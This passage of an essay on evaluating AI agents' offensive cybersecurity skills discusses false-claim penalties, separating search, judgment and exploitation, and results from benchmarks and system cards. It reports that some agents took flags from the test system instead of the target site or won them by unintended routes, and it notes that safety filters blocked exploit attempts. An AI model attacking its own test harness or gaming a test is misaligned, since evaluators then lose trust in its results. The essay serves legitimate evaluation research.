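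The right penalty also depends on the purpose of the test. An attacker who can easily try out each suspected flaw loses little when a claim is wrong, so an evaluator measuring how much a model would help attackers might choose a low c. A test of a tool that sends reports to volunteer maintainers needs a higher c. Publishing the numbers of true and false claims for each target would let readers apply their own penalty.

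### When silence scores too well

A high penalty can make an agent that does nothing score best. With c = 3, the careful agent in the example scores −1, which is lower than the silent agent's score. Kalai and colleagues found the same effect when they tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. Although the instructions stated the scoring rule, all four models scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by never answering.

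Such a result is useful evidence of overconfidence, but it is a poor way to rank security tools. A company would rather have the careful agent's two bugs and one false alarm than an empty report. Results on Target B also don't show whether an agent reported nothing because it read the code carefully or because it barely looked. Evaluators therefore need to report recall on vulnerable targets next to any score for silence on clean ones, preferably using similar programs for both.

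Penalties also make grading errors more harmful. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of long software-security tasks, compares several ways of checking an agent's proof of vulnerability. One strict automatic rule accepted a proof only if it crashed the vulnerable version and the fixed version exited cleanly. This rule rejected 204 (44%) of the 464 successes that the benchmark's full checking process had verified. If a scoring rule subtracted points for every rejected claim, agents would therefore lose points for many real findings.

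If a grader rejects a share e of all true claims and accepts no false ones, a claim has a chance of only q(1 − e) of earning its point. The break-even chance rises to

c / ((1 + c)(1 − e)).

With c = 1 and e = 0.44, a solver would have to be 89% sure instead of 50%. With c above about 1.3, even a solver that is certain of its claim would score higher by not making it. Looser rules can accept too many claims. When any crash of the vulnerable version was enough, the automatic grader accepted 116 of GPT-5.5's results on the benchmark's Linux tasks, 10 more than the full process had verified. An evaluator who cannot check claims reliably should keep the penalty small.

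### Telling the model about the penalty

Kalai and colleagues found that telling models the scoring rule can reverse their ranking. Without mention of scoring, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, so it led on accuracy. The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini, which showed that its earlier deficit had come from its reluctance to guess.

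With a penalty of 1, including the scoring rule in the instructions also raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained less. All the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

A test that states its penalty therefore measures whether a model can adapt its caution to the stakes. If the penalty is unstated, the test also measures how cautious the model is by default. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so the unstated version is closer to ordinary use, such as a developer asking a chatbot to check some code. The stated version is also useful, because a company that builds a code-review product can put a threshold in its prompt.

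How far these results carry over to security is uncertain. Factual questions come one at a time, whereas a model looking for vulnerabilities may have to search a large program before it has a claim to be confident about. Recent security evaluations offer little direct evidence. In 2026, AWS published separate error rates, Conde and colleagues used F1 and F0.5, and EVMbench used recall, so none of them subtracted a stated number of points for each false claim. AWS's proof-of-exploit prompt is probably the nearest equivalent because it made models more cautious, but it also changed the task.

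Stating a penalty for false claims in a security test would also change what the agent knows about the target. Instructions that explain the penalty and accept an empty report suggest that there may be nothing to find, while CyberGym's and BountyBench's prompts suggest that a vulnerability exists. An evaluator who added a penalty to either benchmark and saw fewer false claims could not tell whether the agents were responding to the penalty or to the weaker suggestion that a vulnerability exists. To find out, the evaluator could give a second group of agents instructions that allow an empty report but don't mention a penalty.

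## Whether search, judgment and exploitation are measured separately

Many hacking tests give a model zero whether it fails at search, judgment or exploitation, although each failure has different implications for how dangerous or useful the model is.

A score measures one skill separately if it changes when that skill changes and stays the same when only another skill does. Nobody can adjust a single skill inside a model to check this, but an evaluator can change the target:

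- Adding irrelevant code makes search harder.
- Adding harmless code that looks vulnerable makes judgment harder.
- Turning on a defence that hinders attacks, without fixing the flaw, makes exploitation harder.

If a test measured search, judgment and exploitation fully separately, each change would lower only one of the three scores. Any of the changes can lower a capture-the-flag score, so it doesn't meet this standard. The net score for paired functions comes much closer. The model sees one function and doesn't attack anything, so neither extra code elsewhere nor a defence can affect the result.

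### A grid of the earlier cases

Three design choices mostly determine which skills a score depends on: what the solver receives, whether some targets have no known vulnerability, and what evidence the solver must produce. The table sorts the main cases so far by these choices and omits combinations of the first two columns that do not occur among them.

| What the solver receives | Targets | Verdict or report | Crash | Working attack |
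|---|---|---|---|---|
| An alleged flaw | All vulnerable | *empty* | CyberGym with a description | BountyBench's Exploit task |
| An alleged flaw | Some not vulnerable | Scanner alerts, VEX-Bench, DARPA's broadcast reports | *empty* | *empty* |
| A short piece of code | Some not vulnerable | Paired functions, Deception Benchmark | *empty* | *empty* |
| A whole program or site | All vulnerable | EVMbench, Conde and colleagues | CyberGym without a description | Cybench, BountyBench's Detect task, Wiz Research and Irregular |
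| A whole program or site | Some with no known vulnerability | *empty* | DARPA's final | *empty* |
| A whole program or network | Nobody knows | The university network | CyberGym's search of current software | XBOW's search of public packages |

Most newer benchmarks fit into cells that already have entries. In CyberExplorer (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026), for example, agents choose their own targets among 40 web services on one machine. All 40 are vulnerable, so the benchmark belongs in the same cell as Cybench and BountyBench's Detect task.

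Some cells are empty for good reason. It is pointless to ask whether an alleged flaw is real if the answer is always yes, and a short piece of code often can't run by itself, so it can't crash.

The most important gap is in the fifth row. No case gives an agent a whole program that may have no known vulnerability and accepts a written report, including a report that it found nothing. Such an evaluation would most closely match an ordinary code audit, and it would test search and judgment without requiring an exploit. DARPA's final was close to this, but it required a crash.

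The second row is missing another useful test. An evaluator could describe a flaw, patch it in some of the targets, and ask the agent either to exploit it or to report that it can't. This would test whether an agent gives up on an attack when it should.

### Supplying the vulnerability

The simplest way to take search out of a test is to give the agent the vulnerability. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) does this for 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8 (the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser). The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must use these to build an attack that runs unauthorized code, which lets the agent read a flag.

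Capturing the flag doesn't prove that the agent used the supplied flaw, so a second agent reads the log to check whether it did. Human experts labelled 58 of the successful runs. One of the two judging agents agreed with them on all 58, and the other on 56.

The table shows five of the seven models, each with a limit of two hours per task. The researchers first ran the tasks with standard defences off, then repeated the successful ones with the defences on.

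| Model | Flags | Attacks using the supplied flaw | Still successful with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

The last column directly tests the criterion. The defences changed neither the flaw nor the agent's information about it, so the drop from 157 to 45 reflects the difficulty of exploitation, as the criterion requires.

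The first two columns are harder to interpret. Mythos Preview got 69 of its flags through vulnerabilities other than the ones supplied, and GPT-5.5 got 90 that way. Usually the agent had come across a more useful flaw near the supplied one. Less often, it rejected the supplied flaw as useless and searched for another. A score based on flag counts would therefore partly measure search.

Counting only attacks on the supplied flaw helps, but it could cost a model points for being better at search. An agent that gets the flag another way has little reason to go back and exploit the supplied flaw, so the run counts as a failure even if the agent could have exploited it.

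Judgment affects the score too. Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but succeeded less than half as often. It spent an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they had decided the flaw wasn't exploitable. Some of these decisions may have been right, but a correct decision to stop scores the same as a failed attack. All the experiments together produced attacks on 239 of the 898 flaws, and nobody knows how many of the other 659 can be exploited.

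### Testing each stage and then the whole

*ExploitGym* has no matching test of search. AgentXploit-Bench has one, because it runs the same tasks in three modes. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) collected 72 known vulnerabilities from 12 open-source projects used to build or run AI agents.

- In analysis-only mode, the solver reads the code but can't run it. It gets credit for identifying where an attacker's data enters and which dangerous operation that data can reach.
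- In exploit-only mode, it receives a description of the flaw and has to attack the running software.
- In end-to-end mode, it receives the code and the running software but no description, and has to do both.

The paper's own system uses one agent to analyse the code and a second to attack it using the first agent's notes. Both use GPT-5.1-Codex. An external program checks whether the attack worked.

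If the stages were independent, the end-to-end rate would equal the product of the other two rates. The table compares the end-to-end rate with that product, averaged over three runs. On a direct path, the attacker's data enters through an interface such as an API. On an indirect path, the attacker plants it where the target will read it later, such as in a document.

| Path | Tasks | Analysis only | Exploit only | Product | End to end |
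|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 59 | 74.6% | 91.5% | 68.3% | 59.3% |
| Indirect | 13 | 59.0% | 71.8% | 42.4% | 59.0% |
| All | 72 | 71.8% | 88.0% | 63.2% | 59.3% |

Overall, the product is only about 4 points too high, which could be chance. But this is because two larger errors partly cancel out.

On indirect paths, the product is much too low. The exact relationship is

end-to-end rate = P(found) × P(exploited, given that it was found),

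and the exploit-only rate can differ from the second factor. In the one run that Liang and colleagues break down by stage, the system found 8 of the 13 indirect paths and exploited all 8. The paths it could find were apparently also the easier ones to exploit. With only 13 tasks, though, the difference between 42.4% and 59.0% is about two tasks.

On direct paths, the product of the two stages' success rates is higher than the measured end-to-end rate of 59.3%, and a correlation between the stages can't explain the gap alone. If the second agent had worked as well from the first agent's notes as from a full description, the end-to-end rate would have been at least 74.6 + 91.5 − 100, or 66.1%, even if all its failures had fallen on paths the first agent had found. With three runs, chance may account for part of the remaining difference, but the likelier explanation is that the notes were less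 useful than the description. In the run with a breakdown, the system exploited 35 of the 44 direct paths it had found, or 80%, compared with 91.5% when it had the description.

The exploit-only score therefore depends on how good the supplied description is, and it overstates how well this system exploits the flaws it finds itself.

Neither mode measures judgment separately. In analysis-only mode, a solver can get credit once per task, and wrong reports are not penalized. Liang and colleagues checked all five reports for one project by hand. Two described flaws within the benchmark's scope, one described a real flaw outside it, and two were wrong. Five reports are too few to estimate precision, and every task contains a vulnerability. Also running analysis-only mode on patched versions and having experts check the reports would fill the most important gap in the grid.

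The results for OpenAI's Codex, which used the same model as a single agent, show how much stopping early can matter. Codex succeeded in 38.4% of its 216 runs. In another 92 (43%), it declared itself finished without succeeding, nearly always with budget left. It was then given four times the budget and told to continue until it succeeded or ran out, an instruction that makes sense only because every target is vulnerable. Its success rate rose to 45.8%.

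### An audit in which search almost never failed

In the AgentXploit run with a breakdown by stage, 20 of the 29 failures came from missing the vulnerability. Tarun Koyalwar, a researcher at the security company ProjectDiscovery, found almost the opposite in an audit he presented at the BSides Las Vegas conference in August 2026.

*Watching Agents Work* describes a test on 54 websites, each built as a hacking challenge. Koyalwar used four open models, including Kimi K3, and several Anthropic models, up to Opus 4.8. The models had no source code or hints, and their prompt amounted to an instruction to hack the site.

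He then read the logs of 54 failed runs. In 46 of them, the model attacked the right flaw but couldn't complete the attack. In one, it never found the flaw. His write-up does not explain the other seven. Many of the mistakes were mundane. One model worked out the whole attack but forgot to encode an ampersand. Another read the correct server name in a file and then sent 24 requests to a different server.

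The 54 failures are probably not all the failures in the study. Kimi K3 missed 9 of the 54 sites, and two models from another family solved 32 and 26. If all three tried every site, they failed 59 times in total. Koyalwar refers to an "admissible set" of failures, but his write-up doesn't define it. If the selection favoured runs that had made progress, it would exaggerate how often exploitation was the problem.

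A more basic limit is that every site had a flaw. Most successful attacks began with the model guessing the type of flaw from the look of a page, with remarks such as "this is classic SSRF" (server-side request forgery). On a site built around a vulnerability, a feature that resembles a well-known weakness usually is one. On an ordinary site, the feature is often protected, and the same guess would be wrong. Without clean sites, the audit can't be used to distinguish a model that recognises vulnerabilities from one that suspects them everywhere. GPT-5.6 Sol, which reported vulnerabilities in 92.5% of the safe samples in the Deception Benchmark with the direct prompt, would look excellent at discovery if all the samples were vulnerable.

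The share of failures that come from search also depends heavily on the test. It was about 2% in this audit, 69% for AgentXploit, and between 67.5% and 80% for the older agents that attacked CVE-Bench without a description. These tests used different models and targets, so there is no general answer to which stage limits agents most.

The successes are also ambiguous, because half of them did not follow the intended route. On six sites, models got the flag without an attack, in one case by making an ordinary purchase. Some models took the flag from the test system instead of the site. Koyalwar saw models attack the test system most often when a task had no solution, and attributes this to agents that could not find the intended path and were not allowed to give up. Anyone who adds targets with no vulnerability to a hacking test should therefore isolate the test system strictly and let the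 agent report that it found nothing.

### Whether judgment can have its own score

The argument for clean and patched targets is that an agent can't earn points on them through skill at exploitation. An agent that can exploit any real flaw but can't recognise a working protection could do very well on Cybench and badly on the Deception Benchmark. An agent that reports nothing would pass every clean target, so the test also needs vulnerable ones. Combining both kinds of target gives a score that exploitation skill alone can't raise.

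The main objection to measuring judgment and exploitation separately is that an agent with tools judges code partly by attacking it. Suppose an agent examines 100 suspicious functions, of which 10 are vulnerable. From reading the code, it suspects 9 of the vulnerable functions and 27 of the safe ones. It tries to exploit all 36 and reports only the ones where the attack works.

| | Attacks tried | True claims, on average | False claims |
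|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks work on 50% of the real flaws | 36 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Better exploitation: attacks work on 90% | 36 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Better judgment: suspects only 9 safe functions | 18 | 4.5 | 0 |

Better exploitation nearly doubles the agent's true claims, although it understands the code no better than before. If the agent instead gets better at judging safe code, its claims don't change, but it tries half as many attacks. A test that requires proof therefore barely measures this part of judgment unless it also reports effort, for example as the number of attacks tried per confirmed flaw.

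Letting an agent give a verdict without an exploit doesn't fully separate judgment from exploitation. If the agent can run the code, it can still try attacks to decide what to report, so better exploitation skills will improve its verdicts.

A test that provides no tools and shows only a function removes both exploitation and search, but it also removes information the model may need to judge the code. The check that makes a function safe is often in another file, which is probably one reason agents that could follow code across files did so well on Xiong and Zhang's scanner alerts. Finding that check is itself a small search, so a test that prevents it measures something narrower than an auditor's judgment.

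These objections are good reasons to doubt that any one score can capture judgment alone. But an evaluator could learn more by asking the agent for two lists of suspected vulnerabilities. Before it was allowed to run anything, the agent would read the program and list its suspicions, with a confidence rating for each. It would then test them and submit a final list. Skill at exploitation couldn't affect the first list, and comparing the two would show how much testing had helped. Both lists would have to count towards the score, or the agent might put little effort into the first. Some of the programs would have to be patched versions, so that a short list could be the right answer.

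The first list would still combine search with judgment. The evaluator could separate them by giving a second group of agents the same programs with a few places marked for inspection, some vulnerable and some safe. Any improvement over the first group would come mostly from not having to search.

### What developers test

AI developers report some of the stages of search, judgment and exploitation separately, but they mostly ask for a working attack as evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good example because Astra is the first model to reach the company's Critical level of cybersecurity capability.

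Two of the public benchmarks in the card's cybersecurity section, *ExploitGym* and ExploitBench, supply the vulnerability. SEC-bench Pro and an internal test called Sandbox Bench require the model to find flaws that the evaluators know about. In the expert-led tests, Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, and it succeeded against both. The experts supervised it for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas.

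SEC-bench Pro also runs each proof on a patched copy of the software, but only to check that the model found the listed flaw. The cybersecurity section of the card describes no test on targets chosen to be clean and gives no count of false claims.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI warns that memorization may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw described, then recalled a different published flaw and attacked that one. When OpenAI built a version of the benchmark with flaws published after Astra's training data ends, Astra found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. As in *ExploitGym*, supplying a vulnerability doesn't stop an agent from using another one.

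Irregular's FrontierCyber test comes closest to not promising that a vulnerability exists. The model gets real software or hardware and a security objective, and nobody has planted a vulnerability. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Irregular's predictions of how difficult each challenge would be don't match the results well. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard, and Astra also did better on Hard challenges (39%) than on Medium ones (30%). Difficulty may be hard to predict when nobody knows which flaw a solver will find. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges, and it's impossible to tell from the score whether they missed flaws, failed to exploit them, or faced targets with no feasible way in. Irregular notes that some challenges require a new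 vulnerability while others can be solved with a known one, so the overall solve rate mixes discovery with exploitation.

Anthropic has reported results for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities separately. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* describes a test based on OSS-Fuzz in which a model has to locate vulnerabilities and then exploit them. Claude Opus 5 was nearly as good as Claude Mythos 5 at locating them but well behind at exploiting them. This is good evidence that the two skills can improve at different rates.

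The distinction also affects what users can do with the model. Anthropic lets Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code at every level of access, while SecurityWeek reports that the company blocks exploit generation and penetration testing.

The same question applies to an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* considers it a big jump in exploitation but finds it unclear how much it advanced discovery in practice. The written account of a test sometimes records a difference that the score leaves out. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that some runs showed relevant skill at vulnerability research but never reached a confirmed security impact.

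### What a low score says about risk

A developer might want to use a poor result as evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. Whether that is justified depends on why the model scored poorly.

A low score caused by false claims is weak evidence of safety. The flooding agent in the previous section scored −25.5 with a penalty of half a point per false claim, but an attacker who can test its 60 claims automatically for $2 each would find the three real vulnerabilities for $120.

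GPT-5.6 Sol had a net score of only 0.07 on the Deception Benchmark with the direct prompt, but it solved 34 of FrontierCyber's challenges on real systems when it had tools and a way to check its work.

An attacker who can install the software can test every claim on a private copy, where a failed attempt uses only computing time. Against a company's live service, failed attempts may set off an alarm. False claims then matter to the attacker too, and a score that penalises them is more informative about the risk.

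A low end-to-end score can also hide a dangerous strength. Suppose a model finds 80% of the vulnerabilities in a set of programs but can exploit only 5% of the ones it finds, so its end-to-end score is 4%. An attacker skilled enough to write the exploits could still use most of what the model finds, and a newer model that improved only at exploitation could score far higher. Separate scores for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities would show both risks in advance.

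Refusals can also cause a low score. With OpenAI's default safety filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in *ExploitGym*, and in 88.2% of cases the filters blocked it before it used any tools. Without the filters, it exploited 120 of the supplied flaws, so the first result is evidence about the filters rather than the model's skill.

High scores can also overstate how dangerous a model is. The AgentXploit system succeeded in 88.0% of tasks with a description of the flaw and 59.3% without one, and GPT-4.1's success rate on CyberGym was almost five times as high with the most information as with the least. A model that exploits every flaw it is given may be much less dangerous against software in which nobody has found one yet. However, attackers also use published flaws against systems that nobody has updated, and a test that supplies the vulnerability is the right way to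 measure that threat.

For defenders, the number of false claims matters more. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes using frontier models in government cyber defence. It reports that agents produce possible findings far faster than people can check them, and that weak review leaves the checking to overstretched security teams. It recommends choosing targets carefully and filtering out low-confidence findings before anyone reads them.
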